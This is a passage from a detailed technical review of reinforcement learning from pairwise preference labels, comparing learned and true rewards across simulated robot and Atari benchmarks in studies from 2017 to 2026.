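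The Atari agent learned with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a version of the A3C algorithm that combines steps from all copies of the game in each policy update. The agent played 16 copies at once and updated its policy after every five steps in each, so each update used 80 new steps.

For the simulated robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. This limit is normally enough to keep the agent exploring. But when the reward changes, an agent that has stopped exploring may not find the behaviour that now earns more reward. The researchers therefore added an entropy bonus of 0.01, or 0.001 for Swimmer. This was the only setting of the learning algorithms they adjusted for learning from comparisons.

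### What changed in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss and the shape of the reward model's network, and changed much of what surrounds them.

| | Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Ibarz and colleagues, main method |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | A2C, which uses fresh play | DQfD, which reuses stored play |
| Expert demonstrations | None | Three to nine recorded games |
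| First clips | Untrained policy | Policy that imitates the expert |
| Reward models | Three, averaged | One |
| Choice of pairs | Greatest disagreement | Random |
| Labels kept | The latest 3,000 | All |
| Timing | Three processes side by side | Play, labelling and fitting take turns |

The biggest change was to the agent, which used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih and colleagues introduced for Atari. The network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves that falls from 10 percent to 1 percent early in training.

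A Q-learning agent stores its experience and learns from random samples of it, a technique called experience replay. The store holds the last million steps of play, and the agent draws a batch of 32 steps after every four steps it takes, so it uses a typical step about eight times. This reuse reduces how much the agent has to play, but stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues updated the reward model every 100,000 steps, so a reward saved with the oldest step would be about ten versions out of date.

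The replay buffer did not store rewards. Each time the agent drew a batch, the current reward model calculated the rewards from the stored screens, which kept them up to date. The agent had learned its estimates of future reward under earlier versions of the model, so it still had to correct them through further training.

The agent first trains only on the expert's demonstration games. It then plays, and the judge labels 500 pairs of clips from this play, so the first labels cover somewhat competent behaviour rather than random moves. The reward model trains on these labels, and the agent trains on the demonstrations again, now with rewards from that model. The demonstrations stay in the replay buffer for the whole run. An extra term in the agent's loss penalises it unless its value estimate for the expert's action exceeds its estimate for every other action by at least 1.

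Because of this margin, the scale of the learned reward also affects how closely the agent follows the expert's demonstrations. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a margin of 1 is 20 times the typical spread of the reward for a single step. A larger learned reward would make it easier for the agent to depart from the demonstrations, and a smaller one would make it harder. The labels don't determine the scale, so the researchers had to choose this balance themselves.

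In some runs, the demonstrations also supplied labels without queries to the oracle. A program paired each of the 1,000 clips in the initial comparisons with a random clip from the expert's games and recorded the expert's clip as the better one. These 1,000 extra labels are correct only when the expert's clip really is better, and in Pong the expert lost by eight points on average.

Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because choosing pairs by disagreement had done no better than choosing them at random and had slowed the reward model's updates. To protect the single remaining model against memorisation, they kept the adaptive penalty and dropout, added random noise to the pixels, and penalised large outputs. As a side effect, the output penalty favours the reward function whose average is closest to zero among those that differ only by a constant.

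They also ran the three processes in turn instead of simultaneously. In each of 500 rounds, the agent plays 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The oracle then labels some pairs of clips from that round. On the full schedule of 6,800 labels, it labels about 50 pairs in the first round and about 5 in the last. The reward model then trains on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs, drawn from all the labels so far. It therefore trains on one labelled pair per step of play, about ten times as many as in 2017. With human judges, new labels arrived only about every 12 rounds.

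Ibarz and colleagues' reward model learned to recognise objects on the screen from the labelled clips alone. This duplicates some of the policy's learning, since both networks have to recognise the same objects on the same screens. But training became unstable when the researchers let the two networks share weights, or copied weights from the policy into the reward model. Starting the reward model with layers already trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games.

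Later software made several of these choices optional. In the imitation library, the user can pick pairs at random or by uncertainty, train a single reward model or an ensemble, and set the assumed share of random answers.

Ibarz and colleagues changed so many things at once that a difference in scores between the two studies is hard to explain. They included runs without demonstrations, which they described as the 2017 setup with a different learning algorithm, but those runs also differed from the 2017 ones in the number of reward models, the choice of pairs, the labels kept and the amount of fitting.

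## On the simulated robots, did learned rewards match the true reward?

On average, the learned rewards matched the true reward or came very close. Christiano and colleagues reported that agents trained on 700 oracle labels almost matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight robot tasks, and that agents trained on 1,400 labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Later researchers matched the true reward on harder robots too, but they needed a different method. The claim that learned rewards beat the true reward is shakier, partly because of how Christiano and colleagues set up the comparison.

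### Eight tasks, five runs each

For each task, the researchers used TRPO to train agents on the true reward and on reward models fitted to 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. They ran each condition five times and plotted the average true reward throughout training. Each label compares two 1.5-second clips, so 700 labels cover 35 minutes of robot motion.

They published the results as learning curves, one plot per task, without numerical final scores. In the text they claim a near match for all eight tasks as a group, so it is hard to compare the gaps on individual tasks, such as Walker and Swimmer.

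Some tasks were much better tests than others. The researchers included the single pendulum because it is about as complex as the problems in earlier preference studies, so a match there is not very surprising. Walker and Ant are more demanding because the body has to coordinate several legs. Even on those tasks, the reward was still fairly easy to learn, because the true reward is a simple formula. The hard part is learning to move the legs, which the agent has to do with either reward.

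Training on learned rewards was also less stable than training on the true reward, and the results varied more from run to run, which the averages don't show. This hardly matters on a benchmark, where anyone can average five runs or keep the best one. It would matter more on a task without a score, where people could tell a good run from a bad one only by watching the robot.

### How solid is the lead over the true reward?

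No agent can collect more true reward than one that maximises it perfectly. So if training on the learned reward really did yield more true reward, TRPO must have fallen short of the maximum when trained on the true reward directly. This is quite possible, because TRPO improves a policy in small steps and can get stuck on a mediocre one.

But the learned reward's lead over the true reward was small and came from few runs. With five runs per condition and a similar spread in both, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A slight improvement on one task is probably well below that. The eight tasks together could be more convincing, because if the two rewards were equally good, the learned reward would win on all eight only once in 256 tries. However, Christiano and colleagues report neither the number of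 tasks it won nor a significance test.

They called the result surprising and suggested that it may be because the learned reward is slightly better shaped. The fitted reward model gives positive reward to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward, so the agent gets some reward before it has earned any under the true reward.

### How early credit could help

Suppose a one-legged robot has to crouch before it can leap, and the true reward is 4 for a leap and 0 for everything else. If half of the robot's crouches early in training lead to a leap and half to a stumble, a clip with a crouch beats a clip of standing still about half the time and ties with it otherwise. A reward model trained on few labels may well give the crouch some of the credit, for example 1 for the crouch and 3 for the leap.

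| What the robot does | Total true reward | Total learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Crouches, then stumbles | 0 | 1 |
| Crouches, then leaps | 4 | 4 |

Under the true reward, half of all crouches score no higher than standing still, so the agent needs quite a few attempts to learn that crouching is better. Crouching always scores higher under the learned reward, so the agent crouches more often and gets more practice at leaping.

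Getting the reward sooner also helps. In the version of TRPO that Christiano and colleagues used, a reward that arrives k steps after an action counts towards that action with a weight of (0.995 × 0.97)ᵏ. The discount factor is 0.995, and 0.97 is a setting that controls how much the algorithm relies on the later rewards it observes rather than on its own estimates of them. The weight is about 0.49 after 20 steps and 0.12 after 60. If the leap comes 20 steps after the crouch, a reward given at the crouch counts about twice as much towards the crouch as the same reward given at the leap. The agent's own estimates can make up the difference, but only once they are accurate.

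This explanation requires the reward model to be slightly wrong. The oracle counts only the reward inside each clip, so it labels a crouch followed by a stumble as a tie with standing still. After enough of these ties, the reward model should learn that the crouch is worth nothing in itself, and the shaping should fade. Agents trained on the learned reward outperformed those trained on the true reward with 1,400 labels but not with 700, although one might expect the most shaping with the fewest labels. More labels also correct errors that hold the agent back, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it does mean the explanation needs testing.

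Christiano and colleagues did not directly test whether shaping matters, although one of their other experiments comes close. They trained robots on comparisons of single steps instead of clips. A label for a single step can't spread credit to earlier steps, so if shaping matters, these agents should do worse. They did worse with the same number of labels (700). However, a comparison of two single steps also covers far less behaviour, which would explain the result just as well. The researchers thought many more single-step labels would have closed the gap, which fits a lack of information better than a lack of shaping.

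Reward shaping can help on these tasks. On Ant, people who had been told to prefer an upright robot trained a better agent than the oracle did, apparently because that preference shaped the learned reward. But the oracle's labels depended only on the true reward.

### Was the comparison fair?

Christiano and colleagues describe the entropy bonus on the robot tasks only for the agents that trained on learned rewards. They don't say whether the agents that trained on the true reward also had it, although their wording suggests they didn't. If those agents lacked the bonus, the agents with learned rewards had an extra incentive to explore. That alone might get a robot out of a clumsy gait that TRPO would otherwise keep refining.

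Rerunning the true-reward agents with the same bonus would show how much it mattered. The program *rl teacher* already provides much of what this check needs. A user can train a hopping robot on its built-in reward and then on 1,400 synthetic labels by changing a few command-line options.

The researchers also rescaled the learned rewards but don't mention rescaling the true reward. This difference probably matters less, because TRPO limits how far the policy moves in each update regardless of how large the rewards are. The difference could still affect how well the agent estimates future rewards.

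Comparisons might also help for a reason unrelated to early credit. In another experiment, the oracle gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict these totals. The totals contain more information than comparisons and spread credit over earlier steps in the same way, but the robots did much worse with them. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the size of the rewards varies a lot, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while comparisons smooth out the variation. A smoother reward may also be easier for the agent to learn from, but they did not test that.

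### Harder robots and a stronger baseline

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) repeated the comparison on the Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained two kinds of agents on oracle labels, with ten runs each.

- Preference PPO is their version of the 2017 method. It replaces TRPO with PPO, a newer algorithm that also learns only from fresh experience.
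- PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience. It recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. Before the first label, the agent spends 10,000 steps seeking out unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips show more than aimless twitching.

On all three tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even in runs with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC's success rate on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world collection.

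The failure of Preference PPO suggests that the near match in 2017 depended on the tasks. Lee and colleagues changed the learning algorithm as well as the robots, though, so their test isn't a strict replication. Christiano and colleagues thought a learned reward might beat the true one, while Lee and colleagues treated the agents trained on the true reward as an upper bound. They describe PEBBLE as matching SAC.

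A match also doesn't show that the true reward describes good movement. Lee and colleagues found that an agent trained on the true reward of the Walker task could get the maximum score while walking on one leg.

When PEBBLE's parts were tested separately on Quadruped-walk, the exploration phase before the first label improved both the speed of learning and the final result. The PEBBLE paper attributes this to a better-shaped reward, since the oracle saw more varied clips. But the agent also learns how to move during this phase, which would help it with any reward. As with the entropy bonus in 2017, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a better reward and how much from extra help for the agent.

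In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the comparison fairer by giving the exploration phase to agents trained on the true reward as well. They also set the entropy bonus to zero for PPO agents trained on learned rewards. They divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two matched. For the robot arms, they used success rates instead of returns.

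The tests covered Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk and two Meta-world tasks (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole), again with ten runs. Both PEBBLE and the PPO version did fairly well when the labels were correct. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially the robot-arm ones.

On Quadruped-walk, agents learned more from an oracle that declared some ties than from one that always picked the clip with the higher total reward. The first oracle declared a tie whenever the two clips' totals differed by less than a tenth of what the current policy typically earned over a clip. Labels that follow the true reward more precisely therefore don't always help. Small differences in total reward may have little to do with walking well, and a reward model that fits them has less capacity left for the differences that matter.

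Lee and colleagues also plotted the learned and true rewards of trained agents performing the tasks. The two were reasonably well aligned apart from their scale. If the learned reward were better shaped in the way Christiano and colleagues suggested, it should rise slightly before the true reward. Plots like these could show such a lead, but Lee and colleagues did not measure one.

### Where comparisons still fall short

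In *PEBBLE*, agents trained on the learned reward matched those trained on the true reward when they had enough labels. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) tested PEBBLE and two later methods that learn from comparisons, SURF and QPA, on six Control Suite tasks with a limited number of labels. They also tested their own method, R4, which learns from ratings. For R4, the simulated judge rates one clip at a time, assigning it to a band according to its true reward, with up to 16 bands on Walker-walk.

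All agents used SAC, and every method received the same number of labels. The table gives the final true return, averaged over five runs. The maximum is 1,000.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | R4 (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 246 | 367 | 627 | 737 |
| Walker-stand | 154 | 293 | 215 | 594 |
| Cheetah-run | 464 | 496 | 502 | 748 |
| Quadruped-walk | 107 | 142 | 59 | 501 |
| Quadruped-run | 215 | 120 | 63 | 451 |
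| Humanoid-stand | 30 | 5 | 6 | 537 |

PEBBLE's 107 on Quadruped-walk looks poor next to the match with the true reward that Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 using 1,400 labels. It doesn't contradict their result, but it shows that a match under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

Humanoid-stand, where a humanoid robot has to stand up, is the clearest failure. The agents trained on comparisons learned almost nothing, while R4 reached 537 with the same learning algorithm and ratings based on the same true reward. Since the algorithm could learn the task, the failure came from what the reward models had learned from the comparisons.

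Ratings have an inherent advantage because a choice among 16 bands can carry up to 4 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two clips, and also roughly indicates the size of the reward. Kharyal and colleagues also chose clips differently for R4 and asked for more of the labels early in training. These changes probably don't explain most of the gap, since R4 did about as well without them on two of the three tasks where they tested this.

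They also measured how similarly the learned and true rewards rank the robots' behaviour, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Methods with better agreement trained better agents on Walker-walk but worse agents on Cheetah-run.

| Method on Cheetah-run | Agreement with the true reward | Final true return |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.88 | 464 |
| SURF | 0.84 | 496 |
| QPA | 0.81 | 502 |
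| R4 | 0.60 | 748 |

The differences in return between the three comparison methods are small given only five runs, but R4's lead is large. A reward that agrees less well with the true reward can evidently still train a better agent. Better shaping cannot explain R4's low agreement on Cheetah-run. Rewarding the same events slightly earlier would barely change the total over a whole episode, so a reward shaped this way should still rank episodes much as the true reward does.

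## On Atari, which games did agents learn, and where did they fall short?

Atari was harder than MuJoCo's simulated robot tasks. Agents learned Pong from oracle labels in every study that tried it, but on Breakout they never did as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on the other games depended heavily on the learning algorithm and on whether the agent had an expert's games to learn from. The comparisons caused fewer of the failures than one might expect, since in several games even agents trained on the true reward could hardly find any rewards.

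### Seven games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues give the Atari label counts as 350, 700 and 1,400, but these are the counts for the simulated robot tasks, apparently repeated by mistake. The Atari runs used thousands of labels. Ibarz and colleagues list scores for runs with 3,300 and 5,500 labels.

On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents trained on oracle labels eventually came close too, but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, but they improved a lot, often passing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring about 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. Ibarz and colleagues list a Breakout score of 20 for both 3,300 and 5,500 labels, so reaching 50 presumably took more than 5,500.

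On Enduro, agents trained with oracle labels scored zero. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent rarely does by trying random actions. Agents trained on the true reward struggled for the same reason.

Scoring close to agents trained on the true reward can therefore mean playing well in one game and poorly in another. In Pong, it means winning by about 20 points out of a possible 21. In Seaquest, agents with 5,500 labels scored about 1,200, near the level of agents trained on the true reward, while a professional game tester averaged 74,374. Because both kinds of agent played Seaquest poorly, their similar scores are weak evidence that the reward model had captured the game.

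On Atari, Christiano and colleagues found that labels comparing two clips and labels giving each clip's exact total reward often led to quite different results, but neither kind was better across the games. Because rewards were clipped, the total was little more than the number of good events minus the number of bad ones. Exact totals should have worked better if comparisons carried too little information, so it is unlikely that the agents fell short mainly because they learned from comparisons.

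Part of the gap on Breakout could also come from how the agents used for comparison were trained. Christiano and colleagues list "life loss ending an episode" among their standard Atari settings, but also write that they did not send this signal to the agent. They don't say clearly which applied to the agents trained on the true reward. If those agents did get the signal, it gave them extra information that is valuable in Breakout, where success depends mostly on staying alive.

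### The same kind of labels, a different agent

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained their agents for 50 million steps, as in the 2017 study, and ran each setup three times. In the runs without demonstrations, their agent was a DQN with several later improvements. They compared its scores with the 2017 scores on the six games that both studies covered.

They did not include a DQN trained on the true reward, so the last column of the table gives scores for one from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017). That paper introduced DQfD, the algorithm Ibarz and colleagues used for their main method. For comparison, Hester and colleagues also trained a DQN on the true reward, with much the same improvements as DQfD but without demonstrations.

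| Game | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 5,401 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 275 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 | 20,694 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,863 |

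Agents failed completely at Enduro in the earlier study but succeeded in the later one. The oracle worked the same way in both, and the reward models had the same network and loss, so the change was most likely due to the agent. The DQN's reuse of stored experience may help because it lets the agent learn many times from one lucky overtake.

On BeamRider, by contrast, A2C with a learned reward scored 10,000, about twice what DQN scored even with the true reward. In both games, the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than whether the reward was learned or true.

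In most games, the DQN scored well below its true-reward baseline. With 6,800 labels, it reached 73 percent of the baseline on Enduro, a little over half on BeamRider and Seaquest, 36 percent on Breakout and 28 percent on Q\*bert. It beat the baseline only on Pong. These percentages are probably somewhat too low, because Hester and colleagues took the baseline scores from each agent's best stretch of training, while Ibarz and colleagues reported scores at the end of training.

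### Learned against true reward, with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues also compared their full method with DQfD trained on the true reward, using the scores Hester and colleagues published. Their agents learned from 6,800 oracle labels, the expert's recorded games, and automatic labels marking the expert's clips as better than the agent's first ones. The table also gives the expert's average score and the score for pure imitation, which Hester and colleagues measured by training a network only to predict the expert's actions.

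| Game | Expert | Imitation only | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
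| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true reward on Pong and Private Eye, but scored lower on the other seven games. They reached between 62 and 79 percent of the true-reward score on BeamRider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, about a third on Hero, just over a quarter on Breakout and 4 percent on Seaquest.

Ibarz and colleagues warned that the results were not directly comparable because their agents got so little feedback. Some other differences also matter for individual games.

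- Hester and colleagues took the best window of 3 million steps, averaged over four runs. Ibarz and colleagues took the score after 50 million steps, averaged over three. The best window favours the true reward, especially in games where scores rise and fall during training.
- Hester and colleagues trained for 200 million steps. If they counted single frames, as Atari researchers often do, this equals the 50 million four-frame steps of the later study. If they counted the agent's decisions, their agents played four times as long.
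- Hester and colleagues recorded when games ended and describe no attempt to hide this from the agent. Ibarz and colleagues hid it.
- The "true reward" was a compressed version of the score. Hester and colleagues replaced each reward r with the logarithm of 1 + |r|, keeping the sign. In Private Eye, where one event can bring 25,000 points and another 10, this shrinks the ratio between them from 2,500 to about 4.
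- The agents trained on the true reward spent 750,000 batches on the expert's games before they started to play, against 80,000 in the later study.

The baseline makes the two leads look less impressive. In Pong, the true-reward agent scored 11 with demonstrations but 17 without them. The demonstrator lost by eight points on average, so the demonstrations probably lowered that agent's score, and the long training on them may have lowered it further. Against the true-reward agent trained without demonstrations, the learned reward's lead on Pong shrinks from eight points to about two.

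In Private Eye, pure imitation scored slightly more than DQfD with the true reward, so the true-reward agent gained nothing from the reward. Beating that agent therefore shows that an agent can improve on imitation, not that a learned reward is better than the true one.

Ibarz and colleagues described their results on Pong and Enduro as superhuman. Their agents did outscore the human demonstrator in both games, but the demonstrator lost at Pong, so this is not a demanding standard. In six of the nine games, the agents trained on the learned reward scored below the demonstrator, often far below.

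### What demonstrations added

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Agents trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Hero, they made some progress, but more labels did not help.

The reward model alone does not explain this, since the true reward did not help in the two hardest games either. Even with the true reward, an agent cannot learn from rewards it never reaches. Without demonstrations, Hester and colleagues' DQN scored 0.1 on Montezuma's Revenge and 154 on Private Eye, although it received every reward as it happened.

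The reward model can't learn from comparisons either, because so few clips contain rewards that the oracle labels nearly every pair a tie. The reward model therefore gives the agent no reason to go anywhere new. Expert demonstrations solve this problem by letting the agent start by imitating a player who reaches the rewards. Some of the agent's clips then contain rewards, and the oracle can prefer them to clips without any.

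The agent did not need many recorded games. With a fifth of the recordings, usually a single game, it did much better than with none, and with half it did about as well as with all of them. This makes sense if the recordings help mainly by showing the agent where the rewards are.

Adding comparisons to imitation improved on imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. As Hester and colleagues explain, a network often can't predict a person's actions perfectly even on the games it was trained on, and people may rely on information that the last four screens don't contain. A few wrong moves can then take the agent into situations that the expert never showed. The reward lets the agent learn what to do there.

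In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent much worse than pure imitation unless the researchers added the automatic labels. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain why, but the large share of ties is a likely reason. A reward model trained mostly on ties guides the agent poorly, so the agent drifts away from expert play that it would have done better to copy. The automatic labels teach the reward model that play like the expert's is good.

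The 52,000 points in Private Eye are partly a result of imitation, so they are only weak evidence that oracle comparisons can teach a game with so few rewards. Ibarz and colleagues describe the automatic labels, which need no answers from the oracle, as close to a known form of imitation learning. In that method, a network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for resembling the expert.

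The automatic labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They made no significant difference in most other games and hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert played badly.

Demonstrations can also lower an agent's score. In Enduro, the agent scored 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels, both well above the expert's 641. Once an agent has a better strategy than the expert's, a penalty for departing from the expert's actions makes that strategy harder to use. When Ibarz and colleagues reduced this penalty to zero over the course of training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's guidance, so no single setting was best for all nine games.

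### Is the reward model bad, or the learner?

If an agent trained on a learned reward plays badly, its score doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the agent failed to maximise it. Michaud and colleagues make the same point and recommend examining the reward model directly, which Ibarz and colleagues did.

For one check, they took the most successful run of their full method for each game and stopped training. They let the agent play and divided its play into stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip. For each stretch, they totaled the true and learned rewards separately and plotted one total against the other. They repeated this with stretches of 1,000 steps, which last a little over a minute.

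If the learned reward differs from the true reward only in scale and zero point, all the points lie on a straight line. A different scale changes the line's slope, and a different zero point moves the whole line up or down because all the stretches are the same length.

Errors in the timing of rewards show up mainly in the shorter stretches. Suppose the reward model for Pong gives the agent credit for a point 10 steps before the agent scores it. With 25-step stretches, the credit and the point fall into different stretches about 40 percent of the time, so the plot looks scattered. With 1,000-step stretches, this happens about 1 percent of the time, and the plotted values lie close to a line. A reward model that misses points, or gives credit for things that earn nothing, will usually look bad at both lengths.

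With oracle labels, the learned reward generally aligned well with the true reward, especially over 1,000 steps. In Enduro, it aligned well at both lengths. In Q\*bert, where the player earns points by changing the colour of tiles, the reward model could distinguish a clip with one new tile from a clip with two. The reward model also succeeded in Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that in most games a bad reward model was not the reason for low scores.

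This conclusion is safer for the successful runs than for the failures, because the researchers plotted only the best run for each game, and a reward model from a worse run might have looked different. The plots also cover only what the trained agent does. If it never reaches the second room of a maze, the plot can't show whether the reward model would score that room correctly. An agent may still exploit small timing errors that disappear over 1,000 steps, as happened in some games when Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models.

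### How close can the loss get to zero?

The other check measured how well the reward model fitted its labels. The loss can't fall to zero if some of the labels are ties, because the best possible prediction for a tie is 50 percent, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A clear preference has a minimum loss of zero under the plain formula, so the lowest possible average loss is 0.693 times the share of ties. Ibarz and colleagues call this the label entropy.

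In BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to the floor, while in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest it was 50 to 100 percent higher. Enduro had by far the highest loss relative to the floor, at more than four times as high, even though the agent played the game well and the learned reward agreed closely with the score.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the many pairs of Enduro clips whose scores differ by only a point or so. Failing to predict these preferences raises the reward model's loss, but an agent that avoids crashes and keeps moving will score well even if the model misranks two good stretches of driving that differ only slightly.

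The ratio is also misleading when there are few ties. If 5 percent of the Enduro labels were ties, the floor would be about 0.035. However, the assumption that judges answer at random 10 percent of the time adds at least 0.051 to the loss on every clear preference. If the published losses include this, even a perfect reward model would have a loss of about 0.083, more than twice the floor. Some of Enduro's apparent misfit comes from dividing by such a small floor.

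The opposite problem arises in games with sparse rewards. Suppose 90 percent of the labels are ties, so the floor is 0.624. A reward model that gives every clip the same reward has a loss of 0.693 on every pair, which is only 11 percent above the floor. This loss looks like an excellent fit, although the model has learned nothing. The low ratios in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are therefore much weaker evidence than the alignment plots.

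Ibarz and colleagues also measured the loss on the labels used for training. A network can lower that loss by memorising clips, so a good fit doesn't guarantee good predictions for new ones. The plots are more informative here too, because they show how the reward performs on fresh play.

### Why Seaquest went wrong

Seaquest has the largest gap in the comparison with DQfD, at 500 points with the learned reward and 12,400 with the true reward. The agent did not learn to bring its submarine up for air, which limited its score in every setup.

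Ibarz and colleagues trace this to the hidden endings. The penalty that replaces them is small, and an agent that stays down has more time to shoot enemies. Suppose surfacing takes long enough to shoot four enemies, each worth one unit of reward. Any penalty below four units then makes it better to drown and start again. The penalty applies at the end of a game, so an agent that drowns with lives to spare may lose even less reward.

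Comparisons made this worse because they did not convey how much larger one reward was than another. In Seaquest, collecting a full group of divers and bringing them to the surface earns a much larger reward than shooting an enemy. The agent did not learn the size of this difference, so it had too little reason to surface for the divers either.

Hiding the episode endings changed the task so that it rewarded a different strategy. Even a reward model that perfectly reproduced the oracle's reward, including the small penalty, could have led the agent to drown, so the drowning is hard to attribute to a bad reward model or a bad learner. The agent trained on the true reward probably did not face this problem, because Hester and colleagues kept the endings.

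The gap therefore overstates how badly learning from comparisons failed in Seaquest. A fair test would train an agent on the true reward with episode endings hidden and the same small penalty. If that agent also failed to surface, the penalty would be the cause.

The expert surfaced and scored 74,374 on average, but the demonstrations were evidently not enough to overcome a learned reward that favoured staying down. With the true reward, demonstrations raised the DQN's score from 1,863 to 12,362. With the learned reward, the agent scored 1,000 without demonstrations and 500 with demonstrations and automatic labels.

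### Why Breakout went wrong

In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it. The ball then bounces around behind the wall and breaks many bricks without the agent hitting it. Scores depended greatly on whether an agent learned this strategy, and they varied a lot between runs. An average over three runs may therefore mostly reflect how many of them learned it.

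The expert's games contain no tunnelling. The automatic labels rank these games above the agent's own early play, so they reward a low-scoring style. The agent averaged 85 with demonstrations and automatic labels, and 100 without either.

In Breakout, the reward model trained on synthetic labels had a loss close to its minimum and generally agreed with the score, so it seems to have learned to recognise broken bricks. This suggests that exploration was the main problem. But agents trained on the true reward must have explored the same game, and they scored around 300. It is unclear why a learned reward that looks accurate made the better strategy harder to find.

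Michaud and colleagues' results suggest that this gap isn't specific to comparisons. They fitted a Breakout reward model to exact rewards from an expert's play. With the score visible, an agent trained on this model reached 142 points, compared with 360 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the score hidden, the agents reached 90 and 259 points, respectively. Exact rewards therefore left a similar gap, even though they reported that the model still gave the correct reward at the right times when they hid the score.

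The reward model stayed fixed as the new agent learned, so part of the performance loss may come from situations that the expert's play didn't cover. Small errors that hardly show in a plot of the reward could also matter over thousands of steps. Neither study tested these explanations separately, and the cause of the Breakout gap remains unclear.

### Rahtz's reproduction of Pong

After fixing his normalisation mistakes, Rahtz trained an agent to play Pong from synthetic labels. He left out several parts of the 2017 method. He used a single reward model, picked pairs at random, collected labels at a constant rate, and used only dropout to limit memorisation. He also used the plain Bradley-Terry formula, without assuming that some answers are random.

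His success shows that the basic method works outside the laboratories that invented it, and that it can learn Pong without the more elaborate parts. It provides little evidence about the games the original method struggled with in 2017, since Pong was one of its two easiest.

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz also reports that the reproduction took eight months instead of the three he had expected, and cost about $850 in computing. Near the end, he took a run that had worked on a toy task, in which the agent moves a dot to the centre of a square, and repeated it three times with the same settings. Only one of the new runs succeeded. Most of the Atari averages in the two original studies come from three runs, so a difference between two games or two settings could easily be luck.

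### Later Atari results with oracle labels

The 2017 method was still a baseline in 2024, when *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* compared it with a new method that treats fitting the reward and training the policy as two levels of one optimisation problem. The experiments follow the original Atari setup, with a program that prefers the clip with the higher true reward. On games including Seaquest and BeamRider, the new method beat the 2017 method and performed comparably to A2C trained on the true reward.

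That comparison used the return of the best episode, so an unstable agent could score well with one lucky game despite many bad ones. The comparison also has the original baseline's weakness on Seaquest, where an agent can match A2C without playing well.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) tested learned rewards with agents that trained only on fixed collections of recorded play, so they could not correct a misleading reward by trying things out. For each of five games, the researchers fitted a reward model to 2,000 labelled pairs. They used the same algorithm and settings with learned and true rewards. The scores are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

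| Game | Oracle labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 78.2 ± 7.8 |
| Breakout | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 79.9 ± 42.0 |
| Enduro | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 196.9 ± 4.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| Q\*bert | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,013 ± 1,656 |

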